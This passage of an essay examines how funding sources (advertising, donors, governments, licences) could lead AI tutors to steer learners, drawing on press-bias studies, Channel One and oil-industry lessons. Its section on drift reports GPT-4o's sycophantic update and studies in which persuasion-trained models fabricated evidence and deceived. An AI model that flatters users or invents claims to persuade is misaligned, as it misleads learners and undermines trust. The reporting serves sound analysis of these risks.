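Consumers have trouble disciplining firms that exaggerate, even when they get quick feedback. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which a user's software agent compares recommendations from competing platforms. The platforms can make an item sound better than it is, and the agent learns the item's true value only after the user has consumed it. If the agent keeps no record of which platforms exaggerated, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims a perfect match and the agent in effect picks at random.

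Keeping a record for each platform helps users, but the amount of use needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. In a simulated market built from Amazon data, users who compared platforms did worse on average than if they had stayed with their original one, even when they kept such records. Those users learned each product's exact value after choosing it. Learners seldom get such feedback on their beliefs about history or nutrition, so competition between tutors probably protects beliefs less than it protects purchases.

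Steering in a conversation is also harder for other people to spot than slant in a newspaper article. One expert reader can expose a slanted article because everyone gets the same page, but a tutor writes a different answer for each student, often in private. Comparing the answer with a textbook might turn up nothing, since Qiu and Mei cite research in which a language model's framing shifted attitudes even though the facts stayed the same. Ji and colleagues cite a 179-person experiment in which participants struggled to identify advertisements in a chatbot's replies and sometimes preferred the replies that contained hidden ones.

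#### The buyer is often somebody else

When a school buys the tutor, slanted lessons harm the pupils, but the person who signs the contract may never see one. This lowers L because the people most affected can't cancel. Even a school that learns of a problem may stay, because it has trained its teachers on the system, connected it to its records and paid until the end of the year. A district that would need eighteen months to replace a tutor is more likely to accept an apology and keep the one it has.

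#### Some people overrate what advertisements tell them

In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2024) study a platform with two kinds of user, both of whom learn from advertisements whether a product suits them. Sophisticated users know how often a targeted advertisement appeals to people the product doesn't suit, while naive users underestimate how often this happens.

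An example with invented numbers shows how this distorts a belief. Half of the people who see an advertisement for a revision app would benefit from the app. The advertisement convinces 80% of those who would benefit and 40% of those who wouldn't. A sophisticated student who is convinced by the advertisement puts the chance of benefiting at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. A naive student who thinks the advertisement convinces only 10% of those who wouldn't benefit puts it at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%.

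In the simplest version of the model, unless naive users are nearly as well informed as sophisticated ones, the platform chooses a free plan with so many advertisements that only naive users join. They buy too much of the product, and the extra demand lets the seller raise its price for everyone, so sophisticated users lose as well. Competition between platforms only partly helps, because naive users value the advertisements and don't mind seeing many of them. Platforms are more likely to adopt the advertising plan when advertisements are more misleading.

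Acemoglu and colleagues had social media and purchases in mind. Applying their work to tutoring is an inference, but a plausible one, because beginners tend to rely too much on automated systems and everyone who uses a tutor is learning something new. A sponsor would get the most for its money from the learners least able to discount what they are told.

### What holds operators back

The obvious restraint on steering is the damage a scandal could do to an operator's reputation. In a survey of 48 people reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 64.6% called advertisements in a chatbot's answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. Many worried about hidden advertisements in particular. The sample is very small and people often tolerate things they tell researchers they dislike, but an operator would be rash to assume that customers would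 overlook a scandal.

The size of the loss may depend on where people's trust comes from. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of people who use AI assistants, found that challengers to the market leaders earn trust mainly from people who have used them. The leaders' reputations are at least as good as their own users' opinions of them. A leader therefore has more to lose among people who know it only by name. Trust that comes from use protects against steering less than it might seem to, because users would also come to trust a slightly slanted tutor if it were pleasant and fluent.

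Rival companies have a reason to look for steering in each other's tutors and publicise it, and they employ people who know how to find it. They also offer customers an alternative product. Competition is most effective as a check on steering when families can cancel a tutor in a minute, and least effective when whole districts are locked into multi-year contracts.

Teachers are probably the best check. They know the subject and see many pupils' work, so they can notice that a whole class has left soft drinks out of its essays on sugar. Having more teachers also makes a report more likely. Suppose each teacher has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of spotting the omission and reporting it. With 300 teachers, the chance that at least one does so is about 3%, just below the break-even in the drinks example. With 1,000 teachers, it is 9.5%. These invented figures treat the teachers as independent,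 which overstates the chance of a report if they all prepare their lessons with the same tutor.

Most ChatGPT campaigns aim for clicks or purchases, and a pupil who has come to think better of an industry produces neither. A sponsor that can't measure a change in belief may not pay much for it. This is a good reason to expect less steering of beliefs than of purchases.

But a sponsor that can read the lesson doesn't need to measure learners' beliefs. An oil company can check whether a paragraph on emissions is still there, just as an advertiser can check a newspaper's coverage. Ellman and Germano expect advertisers to judge a paper's slant better than most readers do because advertisers have more at stake, which would give them more influence than their share of revenue suggests. Donors, governments and owners seldom expect quick sales, so control over the text may be enough for them.

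Operators can also sell labelled advertisements, which are less risky than slanted answers. Xu and colleagues propose a system in which the model writes an answer without advertisements, and an auction then places finished, labelled ones between its paragraphs without changing any of its sentences. A company that wants customers can buy one of these slots, so it has less reason to pay for a slanted answer, but a slot doesn't help a company that wants a fact left out. Labels may also put users off. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which disclosing an advertisement for a product that users had asked about lowered their trust in the AI. An operator that sees this effect in its own data might be tempted to make the labels less noticeable.

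### Drift

The rule describes an operator weighing an offer. Steering can also happen without an offer, through the drift described in the first section.

Software companies constantly test small changes by showing the old version to some users and the new one to others, then keeping whichever scores better. A company with a free tutor might keep changes that raise advertising revenue. One change might make answers about diet end with a recipe suggestion, and the next might make them a little more cheerful. If conversations about recipes attract advertisers and warnings about soft drinks tend to end the chat, the versions the company keeps will give fewer warnings. In the earlier invented example, the share of answers containing a statement about soft drinks fell from 90 in 100 to 55. Seventy changes could do that if each removed half a percentage point. To detect the first of them reliably,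 someone would have to be counting mentions of soft drinks already, and would have to compare nearly 58,000 answers from each version.

This can happen to a company that doesn't want it to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update, released on 25 April 2025, that made GPT-4o flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Willison quotes OpenAI's early diagnosis that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may together have made the model sycophantic. One of these changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", but the company released it because it had done well in comparison tests with real users.

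OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. No sponsor was involved and nobody has shown that revenue drove the changes, so the episode is evidence of the mechanism but not of a financial motive. It ended quickly because the flattery was easy to see and users complained, whereas pupils would be unlikely to complain about a missing fact.

Experiments suggest that rewarding persuasion has unintended effects. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to compete for sales, votes and engagement, and small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception and disinformation.

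Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to beliefs in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used records of criminal trials in London between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and argued from a fixed list of evidence, while a larger model played a juror and reported how likely it was to convict. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the training rewarded the prosecutor only for shifting the juror's reported likelihood of convicting.

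Before training, the smallest model raised a stubborn juror's belief by 49 percentage points from a starting point of 10%. After training, it raised the belief by 86 points. The number of claims it invented as evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six, although nobody had instructed it to deceive. The habit carried over to a nutrition-advice task that the model had not been trained on. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication.

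The models were small and the juror was simulated, so the size of the effect in a classroom is unknown. But a tutoring firm can end up with a dishonest tutor without rewarding dishonesty. Wei and colleagues got the best balance by combining guidance on acceptable methods with penalties for unacceptable ones. This suggests asking an operator what its training and product tests penalise as well as what they reward.

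Drift can occur even where a deliberate deal would fail the B > p × L test, because nobody carries out the test. Discovery (p) is less likely because there is no contract to leak or go-between to talk. The loss (L) may also be smaller, since the company can truthfully say it never meant to steer learners.

### What the advertising pays for

If advertising creates these temptations, removing it would be the simplest remedy, but this would also remove a source of funding for tutoring. In the model by Ji and colleagues, advertising funds access for people whom subscriptions alone would leave out, who might include pupils whose families can't afford a tutor.

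The model gives each plan a quality q and an advertising intensity α between 0 and 1. Advertising spoils part of the service, so the user receives

q(1 − δα)

where δ is the share of quality lost at full intensity. Since advertisements earn more beside better answers, the platform has a reason to improve even a free plan. Ji and colleagues then ask what happens if a regulator caps α.

In the worked example, consumers' total benefit is 0.032 with no limit on advertising, 0.042 under a complete ban and 0.049 with a cap of 0.78. The moderate cap gives consumers about 18% more than the ban because it keeps some of the advertising revenue that funds service at the bottom while preventing the worst damage to that service. The example makes the strong assumption that full advertising destroys 90% of the service's quality. With other values, tightening the limit hurts consumers. Whenever some people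 get no useful service even with unlimited advertising, slightly tightening the limit from there makes consumers as a whole worse off. A regulator should therefore consider a moderate cap but not adopt the figure of 0.78.

The model has a single platform that always delivers the plan it advertised, and its users differ only in how much they value quality. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the platform keeps its promise is a substantial assumption, because users may be unable to monitor sponsored responses. They don't model beliefs, and they leave open whether income tied to purchases would intensify steering. Users in the model take any loss of quality into account when they choose a plan, so the model can't represent a pupil who is misled but satisfied. If such pupils are common, the case for a stricter limit is stronger than it appears from these numbers. A cap on the quantity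 of advertising also wouldn't stop a donor from trying to have a paragraph removed.

Acemoglu and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from a model in which advertisements do mislead people. The best feasible policy in the model still allows some advertising, because advertisements also inform people. A tax on digital advertising revenue can make users better off.

### What each source of money predicts

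The theory predicts steering towards products most clearly when a tutor company earns referral fees or advertising revenue, because both the company and the seller can see from sales what the steering was worth. It predicts steering of beliefs most clearly when one large payer cares about a subject on the syllabus and can read the lessons. This describes some donors, governments and owners better than ordinary advertisers. Economists have measured advertisers' influence on newspapers, but the conditions below for tutors are inferred from the theory.

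| Source of money | Steering pays when | It pays less when |
|---|---|---|
| Learner subscription | Learners can't tell whether they are improving, and praise sells renewals | An outside exam soon shows what they have learned |
| School or university licence | One buyer provides much of the revenue and is sensitive about a topic | Many schools with different views use the same version, and teachers read the lessons |
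| Advertising | The operator keeps product changes that raise advertising revenue, and advertisers' interests overlap with the syllabus | The operator sells labelled slots and keeps advertising results away from the people who train and instruct the tutor |
| Referral fees | The tutor earns a commission on a course or book that learners can't easily compare with others | Learners can see the commission and the alternatives |
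| Use of data | Longer or more personal chats are worth more to the owner's other businesses | The contract stops the owner from reusing the chats |
| Donations | A donor who could withdraw a large part of the budget has a stake in a subject the tutor teaches | Many donors give, and the largest have committed their money for years |
| Government deal | The ministry can edit the system prompt and outsiders can't read it | Independent teachers and researchers can read and test the lessons |
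| Free student access | The owner counts on students' later loyalty, and lessons touch on its products or its rivals | Students use several tutors and can switch easily |

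## Checking the prediction against advertising-funded media

Newspapers and magazines took money from advertisers with a stake in their coverage long before AI tutors existed, and libraries keep the back issues. Researchers can therefore compare what a publication printed with who was paying it at the time. They can't assign advertising at random, so every study below has to account for reasons other than money that an advertiser might get more favorable coverage.

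### Praise for advertisers' products

*Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2005) compares mutual fund recommendations from 1997 to 2002 in three personal finance magazines (*Money*, *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* and *SmartMoney*) with those in two newspapers (the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*). *Money* published a yearly list of 100 recommended funds. In an average year, 83.8% of the fund companies that had spent more than $1 million on advertising in the magazine had at least one fund on the list, compared with 7.2% of companies that hadn't advertised there.

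Big companies run more funds and may run better ones, so this gap proves little. Reuter and Zitzewitz therefore compared funds of the same type and controlled for fees, past returns, independent ratings, size, and the company's advertising elsewhere. At each of the three magazines, a company's advertising there over the previous year still predicted favourable mentions. At *Money*, an extra $1 million of advertising raised a fund's chance of making the list by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with a typical chance of 0.5%. When they used their statistical model to redraw the list without advertising's influence, eight or nine of the 100 funds changed. At the other two magazines, more than a fifth of the recommendations changed.

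The newspapers showed no such effect. Mutual funds supplied 3.8% of advertising revenue at the *Journal* and 1.1% at the *Times*, but between 15% and 28% at the magazines. Reuter and Zitzewitz take this as a sign that publications favour an industry they depend on. That seems right to me for the magazines, but five publications are too few to establish it.

The *Journal*'s column, for example, mostly reported news about funds, both good and bad, so its editors had fewer favours to give.

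The main weakness is that media mentions could be what leads companies to advertise. VoxEU's *Media attention and investment decisions* describes funds that advertised more after they made a newspaper's ranking. Reuter and Zitzewitz count only advertising that came before a mention, and they find that companies that began advertising in *Money* in the six months before the list were more likely to appear on it. They still can't rule out that some companies suited a magazine's readers in ways their data don't capture.

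In 1996, editors at all three magazines stated in print that advertisers had no influence on what they published. Reuter and Zitzewitz allow that the bias may have been subconscious. An auditor should therefore test whether a tutor company's separation rule works, even when the people who wrote it are sincere.

Readers seem to have lost little. After a favourable mention in one of the magazines, investors typically added money worth 7–8% of the fund's assets over the next year, but the advertisers' funds performed about as well as the ones they displaced. With so many similar funds to choose from, a magazine could favour an advertiser without much harm to readers. A tutor makes many similar choices, such as which worked example to use or which book to suggest next. But it also chooses between options that are not interchangeable, such as whether to mention soft drinks in a lesson on sugar,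 and the learner could lose more from bias in those choices.

Reuter and Zitzewitz also describe two other studies. In one, *Wine Spectator* gave advertisers' wines slightly higher scores than one would expect from the scores in *Wine Advocate*, which takes no advertising. About half of the difference was associated with the magazine's choice of which advertisers' wines to taste again. The other study found that the press was just as likely to break the news of accounting fraud at companies in industries that advertise heavily as at companies in other industries. That study had advertising figures only for whole industries, so it could have missed a publication that protected its own advertiser.

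### Less space for bad news

Recommendations are about products, but two other studies are more relevant to beliefs because they concern facts that could change what people think of a company or a government.

Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021) compared American newspapers' coverage of car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014 with carmakers' advertising in the same newspapers. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by carmakers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. The difference was largest for severe recalls, which do the most damage to a carmaker's reputation.

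Recalls make a good test because readers want more coverage of them and advertisers want less. A carmaker presumably advertises where many people drive its cars, and those people would want more news of a recall, so readers' tastes can't easily explain why they got less. Recalls are also public, so researchers can count the ones a newspaper didn't cover. The study is observational, though, and a carmaker might prefer to advertise in newspapers that were already less critical of business. Beattie and colleagues also find that less coverage was associated with more fatal accidents, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

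In *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011) studied government advertising in Argentina's four main newspapers from 1998 to 2007. They compared how much front-page space each paper gave to corruption in the current national government each month with how much the government spent on advertising in that paper. When the spending was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference, here 260,000 pesos at 2000 prices), the paper gave these scandals 0.23 of a front page less that month, or 18% of a standard deviation in coverage.

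Political sympathy could also explain the link, since a government may give more advertising to papers that already support it. To address this, Di Tella and Franceschelli compared each newspaper with itself under the same president. The link shrank by more than half but did not disappear, and the figure of 0.23 comes from this stricter comparison. They found no link between government advertising and coverage of scandals in the police, the church and the trade unions, so the papers hadn't lost interest in scandal generally. The result is still a correlation, which could arise if a government avoids placing its ads next to corruption stories.

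The newspapers mostly gave scandals less space rather than ignoring them. After controlling for political sympathy, the researchers found no reliable link between advertising and whether a paper broke a story or how long it took to pick one up. Sales may explain this. At the two largest papers, breaking one more scandal was associated with about 790,000 extra copies sold that month, so silence would have been expensive. However, the method compares papers with one another, so it can't detect a scandal that all four left out.

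Di Tella and Franceschelli also roughly estimate whether the exchange would have been profitable if the correlation were causal. For each front page it gave up, a newspaper would have gained 1.15 million pesos in advertising and lost 2.07 million in sales. It would have profited only if each unsold copy saved at least 0.51 pesos in printing and other costs, out of a cover price of 1.15 pesos. The loss comes from readers buying fewer newspapers, whether or not anyone discovers the bias, whereas a tutor that drops a paragraph probably loses no users.

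Governments can reward or punish a newspaper through advertising and by other means. Di Tella and Franceschelli cite a report that a provincial government withdrew nearly all its advertising from the newspaper *Río Negro* in the month that it covered a bribery scandal involving the governor. Argentina's Supreme Court later ruled that the province had violated the newspaper's right to free speech. Di Tella and Franceschelli also quote an account of favours to the owner of *Clarín*, the best-selling daily, including a ten-year extension of its cable television licences, which would not appear in advertising receipts.

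### When advertising made newspapers more independent

Advertising can also free a publication from a more demanding payer. In the 1880s most American newspapers were officially aligned with the Republican or Democratic Party. The parties supported them through public printing contracts, among other means. Brooklyn, for example, could pay up to $100,000 (about $1.5 million in 2000 dollars) to four official party newspapers for publishing its laws. In return, the parties expected loyalty. When the Democratic *Free Press* in Detroit refused to back the party's presidential candidate in 1872, its editor had to raise money to buy out a co-owner who disagreed.

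*Newspapers and Parties* (Petrova, 2011) shows that newspapers were more likely to be independent of parties in places where advertising brought in more money. In the working-paper version (Petrova, 2009), a newspaper was 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to be independent when local advertising rates, adjusted for circulation, were one standard deviation higher. The difference is small in any one year, but the growth of advertising rates accounts for about a third of the growth in independent papers in the sample between 1881 and 1886.

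Richer towns might have wanted independent papers anyway, so Petrova looked at city regulations in Massachusetts. Some cities restricted outdoor advertising, which made newspaper space more valuable, while others restricted the distribution of handbills and newspapers, which made it less valuable. Many of these rules followed a scandal in 1873, when someone painted a patent medicine advertisement on a rock near Niagara Falls. The rules probably had little to do with newspaper politics, so the changes they caused in advertising income were close to accidental. Excluding Boston, where rates were unusual, the effect was between 6 and 10 percentage points.

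Advertising revenue did not always make newspapers independent. They were less likely to be independent in county seats, where local officials had more printing contracts to give out, and in the presidential election years of 1880 and 1884. "Independent" here means only that editors could print what they wanted. Petrova notes that the independent papers were not necessarily less biased than the party ones.

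For an AI tutor, a ministry or a dominant donor is the closest parallel to a political party. A tutor that earned money from thousands of small advertisers could more easily refuse a ministry that wanted a chapter of history removed. But those advertisers might want other things from the tutor, as the carmakers did, and removing the ads could give one of the remaining payers more power. A buyer should therefore compare the whole set of payers with and without advertising.

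### What happened to web search

Search engines are the closest technical precedent because, like AI tutors, they use software to choose what each person reads. In an appendix to the paper that introduced Google, Brin and Page (1998) predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". When someone searched for "cellular phone", their prototype returned a study of how phone calls distract drivers as a top result. They thought a search engine that sold phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

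Brin and Page worried most about bias that nobody would notice. One search engine, OpenText, had reportedly sold the top places in its results, and the outcry contributed to its failure. A search company could instead add a small bonus to the scores of friendly firms and subtract a little from their competitors' scores, and Brin and Page expected the market to tolerate this. They also described a major search engine that did not return a large airline's homepage when someone searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search, which it would not have needed if the engine had worked properly. Google later came to earn most of its revenue from advertising, and *Trustworthy AI Means Public AI* (Schneier, 2023) revives the warning in an argument about AI.

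#### How search engines separated ads from results

Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, examined 12 search sites after a campaign group complained about hidden advertising. In a public letter (FTC, 2002), the staff distinguished paid placement, where a website pays for a higher position, from paid inclusion, where it pays to be among the sites the engine searches. Eleven of the 12 sites already separated paid placements from other results, though often under vague labels such as "Featured Listings" or "Resources". None of the companies that used paid inclusion explained it adequately. The staff recommended clearer labels but no formal action.

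Paid inclusion is the closer parallel to steering a tutor through the material it retrieves, because neither creates a separate box on the screen to label. Search companies disclosed paid inclusion less well than they disclosed payments for separate boxes, and tutor companies may well do the same.

The FTC letter cites a national survey in which 60% of American internet users had not heard that some search engines took fees to list sites more prominently. 30% said they would be less likely to use a search engine that clearly disclosed such fees, while 56% said it would make no difference. Honest labels would therefore have driven away some users, but probably not most.

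#### Whether the separation held

Labels on search ads improved at first and then got worse. In Search Engine Land's *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance*, a journalist who had covered the industry since 1996 complained that the agency seemed to be failing to enforce its own guidelines. When the FTC wrote to search companies again in 2013, it said that many search engines had followed its original advice after 2002 but that compliance had since declined, according to a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. A tutor company could likewise weaken its labels without breaking any single promise, by making them slightly paler in each redesign.

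This history concerns whether people could tell the ads from the results. There is less evidence on the harder question of whether advertising money affected the unpaid results. *Search Engines* (White, 2008) presents a theoretical model in which a search engine with no rivals has a reason to keep its unpaid results below their best quality, even when improving them would cost nothing, much as in the airline example. In the model in *Integration and Search Engine Bias* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2014), a search engine that also owns a publisher may favour its own content but need not.

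The evidence about owners is firmer than the evidence about advertisers. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping comparison service more prominently in search results than rival services, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. No outside advertiser had paid for that advantage, so a separation rule that mentions only advertisers would not have covered it.

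### How closely tutors resemble the press

The evidence from the personal finance magazines suggests that dependence on one industry matters a great deal. By that standard, advertising currently gives OpenAI little reason to steer learners' beliefs. Even if a single industry bought every ad in ChatGPT, it would supply about 2.5% of the company's revenue, which is closer to the figures for the two newspapers than to those for the magazines. The comparison is rough because the press figures are shares of advertising revenue, not total revenue. It would also change if OpenAI came close to its 2030 advertising targets.

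Other tutors have more concentrated funding. The ExxonMobil Foundation gave about 7% of recent contributions to Khan Academy, a share between those of the newspapers and the magazines. A small company with one ministry as its only large customer is in a much weaker position, more like the media in the Argentine province of Tierra del Fuego, which on average got about 75% of their advertising income from government agencies.

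Beattie and colleagues found that newspapers with more rivals for readers were less biased towards advertisers in their coverage of car recalls, while competition from online platforms for advertising made the bias worse. AI tutors face both kinds of competition, though competition for learners does little to help pupils whose school is tied to a contract. If more chatbots start selling advertising and the price of advertising falls, weaker companies may find it harder to refuse an advertiser's request.

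The press studies give less support to the idea that bias occurs only when readers can't check the claims. Anyone could look up a recall or a fund's past returns, and an Argentine reader could buy a second newspaper. Bias appeared anyway, probably because people rarely look for a story they don't know is missing. A pupil's inexperience would make steering easier, but these results suggest that experienced adults can miss it too.

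The studies also do not establish that omission is more common than falsehood, because they measured which funds a magazine recommended and how much coverage a paper gave a recall or a scandal, not whether the sentences were true. In the magazines, the bias showed up as extra praise for advertisers, with only weak evidence of muted criticism. The studies do show that a payer can benefit from selection and emphasis alone, so an auditor who only checks a tutor's facts could miss the same kind of bias.

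Journalists also have a professional rule against favouring advertisers. Reuter and Zitzewitz think it developed because doing so would otherwise be so profitable. Teachers have professional standards too, but the people who write a tutor's system prompt or choose its training data may not be teachers, and they have no equally old tradition of refusing sponsors.

A newspaper also can't withdraw an issue once it has been distributed, so researchers could measure bias in the press years later from saved copies. A tutor's past answers may survive only in the operator's logs and in learners' private accounts. To repeat the recall study on a tutor, outsiders would need the operator's help or would have to start collecting answers before they knew which sponsor to suspect.

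## Checking it against sponsored lessons and educational technology

Pupils, unlike newspaper readers, usually have to take whatever lesson the school gives them. Companies have paid to reach American classrooms since at least the 1940s. Some bought pupils' attention, some collected their data, and some wrote the lessons. Only the companies that wrote lessons could steer teaching directly, so evidence that a company sold attention or data doesn't show that anyone changed what pupils were taught.

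### Channel One: two minutes of advertisements a day

Channel One was a daily television programme for American secondary schools, with ten minutes of news and features and two minutes of commercials. Drew Tiene's *Channel One* (1993) describes how Whittle Communications, the company behind it, offered schools a satellite dish, two video recorders, a television for every classroom and the cabling to connect them in return for showing the programme. More than 12,000 schools accepted, and the programme reached about eight million teenagers a day.

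In return, schools agreed to show the programme on at least 90% of school days, according to Eggerton's *Channel One Going Dark*. In a 180-day year, that comes to nearly five and a half hours of commercials. No individual pupil had to watch, but Channel One could end the contract if it objected to how a school showed the programme.

Pupils did learn some news from the programme. Tiene gave a 27-question quiz to 303 pupils who had watched it for two weeks and 216 pupils at schools without it. The viewers got 60% right and the others 52%, a difference of about two questions. Of the 39 teachers who answered a survey, two thirds thought the equipment and programming made the advertisements worth putting up with.

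#### What the advertisements did

*Commercials in the classroom* (Brand and Greenberg, 1994) compared 373 pupils at schools with Channel One and 454 at schools without it. Brand and Greenberg gave more detail in a response published by ASCD, an American association of educators. The pupils came from two pairs of Michigan high schools, matched on income, racial composition, test scores and spending. Viewers gave higher ratings to all five advertised products they were asked about. When asked which brand they would buy in eight product categories, viewers were also more likely to name one advertised on Channel One. The gap averaged 4% and reached 9% for sneakers and mints.

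However, viewers were no more likely than other pupils to have recently bought the 12 advertised products listed. The advertisements may have changed what pupils said they wanted without changing what they bought, or the survey may have been too crude to detect a small change.

The study also measured materialism, a more general attitude than liking a particular brand. Pupils responded to five statements about money and possessions, such as "money isn't everything", and were scored from 5 to 35. Viewers averaged 17.3 and non-viewers 16. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but nobody had tested the pupils before their schools signed up, so the viewers may already have been more materialistic. Even if Channel One caused the difference, no sponsor had asked for it. It would be a side effect of many advertisements for unrelated products.

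*Benefits and costs of Channel One in a middle school setting* (Austin, Chen and colleagues, 2006) describes a later experiment with 240 pupils in the seventh and eighth grades. The pupils remembered an average of 3.5 advertisements and 2.7 news stories a week, according to *Attention to Ads Examined in Study of Channel One* (Tonn, 2006). News had five times as much airtime, so they remembered about six times as many advertisements as stories per minute of airtime. Some of that difference probably came from repetition, since many of the commercials also ran on television at home.

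The pupils reported buying an average of 2.5 advertised items over the previous three months. This figure alone is weak evidence of the advertisements' effect, because every pupil in the experiment watched Channel One and teenagers buy a lot of snacks anyway.

Austin and colleagues designed the experiment to test a remedy, a lesson on how media and advertising work. Pupils randomly assigned to the lesson became more sceptical of advertisers and remembered more of the news. Bruce Pinkleton, one of the researchers, warned in WSU's summary that such training would not eliminate the effects of advertising. The pupils also misunderstood their school's role in producing the programme. Pupils could similarly mistake an AI tutor's answer for their school's view because the school chose the tutor.

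#### Who asked about the advertisements

Channel One's defenders cited customer satisfaction. The company claimed that 99% of schools renewed and that 93% of teachers in a survey of 156 schools would recommend the programme (Los Angeles Times, 1997). Satisfaction among buyers is weak evidence about the effects on pupils, who have no say in renewals.

The best-funded research did not settle the matter either. Brand and Greenberg say that researchers in a three-year study paid for by Whittle were not allowed to examine the advertising. A school considering an AI tutor should therefore ask what researchers were allowed to measure in the vendor's studies, as well as what they found.

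Channel One lasted until 2018. Its final owner, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, gave strategy and return on investment as the reasons for closing it.

#### A payer that reached the news

None of these studies shows that advertisers altered the news. The sociologist William Hoynes reviewed 96 news items from 36 programmes and concluded that Channel One's main purpose was to deliver a teenage audience to advertisers, according to Education Week (1997). But news can also lack substance because of a small budget or a wish to entertain.

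The strongest evidence of changed content involves a government. In On the Media's *Anti-Drug News Programming* (2001), the reporter Dan Forbes describes a scheme run by the White House drug policy office. A broadcaster that sold the office an advertisement owed it a second one free, but could meet part of that obligation by airing programmes with suitable anti-drug messages. This freed airtime that the broadcaster could sell to someone else.

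In the first half of one school year, the office accepted one out of ten news segments that Channel One submitted for credit. The rejected segments included one on Colombia and one on the death penalty. An evaluator criticised the Colombia segment for suggesting that American military involvement might become too extensive, and thought the death penalty segment said too much about unjust sentencing and too little about drugs. The office told Channel One what it wanted, and in the second half of the year it accepted seven out of eleven.

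Forbes concludes that the office was helping to shape the news. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, but Channel One could also have produced it by choosing more carefully which finished segments to submit. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the news before and after the feedback, including segments that Channel One never submitted. Still, Channel One had an unusually clear incentive to steer, because the payer read the content and tied money to its message. A ministry that paid a tutor company according to how lessons covered a subject would create the same incentive.

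### Oklahoma's oil and gas lessons

The Oklahoma Energy Resources Board (OERB) goes further than Channel One's advertisers because it supplies the lessons. Oklahoma's lawmakers created it in 1993 with the state's oil producers and royalty owners. It collects 0.1% of gross revenue from oil and gas wells, and contributors can ask for refunds. By law, it must spend at least half of the budget left after refunds and administrative costs on cleaning up old well sites. Oil and gas companies, petroleum purchasers and royalty owners fill its 21 board seats.

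#### How teachers came to use them

Teachers who attend a workshop get professional development credit, $100, a curriculum guide that follows the state's standards and an equipment kit worth up to $1,200, according to OERB's *Building a Better Oklahoma* (2025). Those who teach the material can also take their class on a free museum trip. In the 2025 financial year the board trained 925 teachers and gave them about $466,000 worth of equipment, or about $500 each. Calculators and glass beakers are useful in any science lesson, and Oklahoma's schools have been short of money.

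OERB (2026) claims its lessons have reached 2.6 million pupils at a cost of $66 million, or about $25 a pupil. It also says every school district in the state uses them, though a district might count even if only one of its teachers uses them.

In the Center for Public Integrity's *Oil's pipeline to America's schools* (2017), first-grade teacher Jennifer Merritt said she chose the lessons because they were factual, free and right for the children's age. She probably wouldn't have taught energy at all without them. The state education department promoted the lessons in newsletters but had not reviewed them in two decades.

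#### What the board put in and left out

The lessons teach real mathematics and science using examples from the oil industry. Pupils work out the mileage of tanker trucks or the slope of a pipeline. In a picture book for younger children, a boy called Petro Pete wakes to find his toothbrush and bicycle tyres gone, and decides that "having no petroleum is like a nightmare". One guide tells teachers that companies spend more on protecting the environment than on drilling new wells.

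The Center for Public Integrity's reporters found almost nothing in the lessons about climate change or any other drawback of fossil fuels. Charles Anderson, who develops environmental curricula at Michigan State University, thought the board was open about favouring the industry. In WYSU's *Reading, Writing And Fracking* (2017), he judged that the lessons did not appear to distort science deliberately. But he complained that they told "half the story".

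Other industry-backed lessons promote views as well as omitting information. The Center also describes a national programme whose sponsors included BP and Shell. It claimed that it was too soon to tell whether the earth was warming and that "a little warming might be a good thing".

#### Whether this was steering

Danny Morgan, an oil executive who chaired the board in 2017, replied that the board used no public money. He pointed to its campaign to keep children from playing on pumpjacks, but declined to say why the lessons didn't cover global warming. Supporters also say that such programmes interest children in science and help the industry recruit future workers. Melinda Anderson, a sixth-grade teacher, had worried about influencing her class but came to consider the material informational and unbiased.

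A fair comparison is with lessons by an author who had the same budget but no stake in oil. That author might also have said little about climate change, because Oklahoma had adopted a weaker version of national science standards and teachers there told a researcher that the subject felt impolite. But the author would have had little reason to leave out almost every other drawback of oil, or to build so many lessons on it. Steering therefore seems the most likely explanation, although no published minutes show the board deciding to omit climate change from a lesson.

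Such records exist for another of the board's projects. More than 900 earthquakes shook Oklahoma in 2015, and polls showed that they were hurting the industry's image. An advertising firm then made videos about the earthquakes for the board, whose members insisted that the videos name no cause. Soon afterwards, state officials acknowledged that underground wells for fracking waste were probably to blame. These were public information videos, but the same firm also made some of the school materials.

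None of this shows what pupils came to believe. In 2016, 46% of adults in Oklahoma thought human activity was the main cause of global warming, compared with 53% nationally. Oil jobs and local politics could easily account for that gap without any effect from the lessons.

The industry appears to have believed that lessons worked. The Center cites an internal history of the American Petroleum Institute, the main oil lobby group, which describes a 1946 survey of 10,000 Americans. People who knew more about the industry liked it more, so the survey's author recommended public education. But people who already liked the industry may have been more likely to learn about it. The industry kept paying for lessons for decades on weak evidence, even though, according to the section on incentives, sponsors should be reluctant to pay for a change in belief they can't measure.

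An AI tutor that retrieved its answers from free lessons like these could spread the same gap further, without any workshops or equipment kits.

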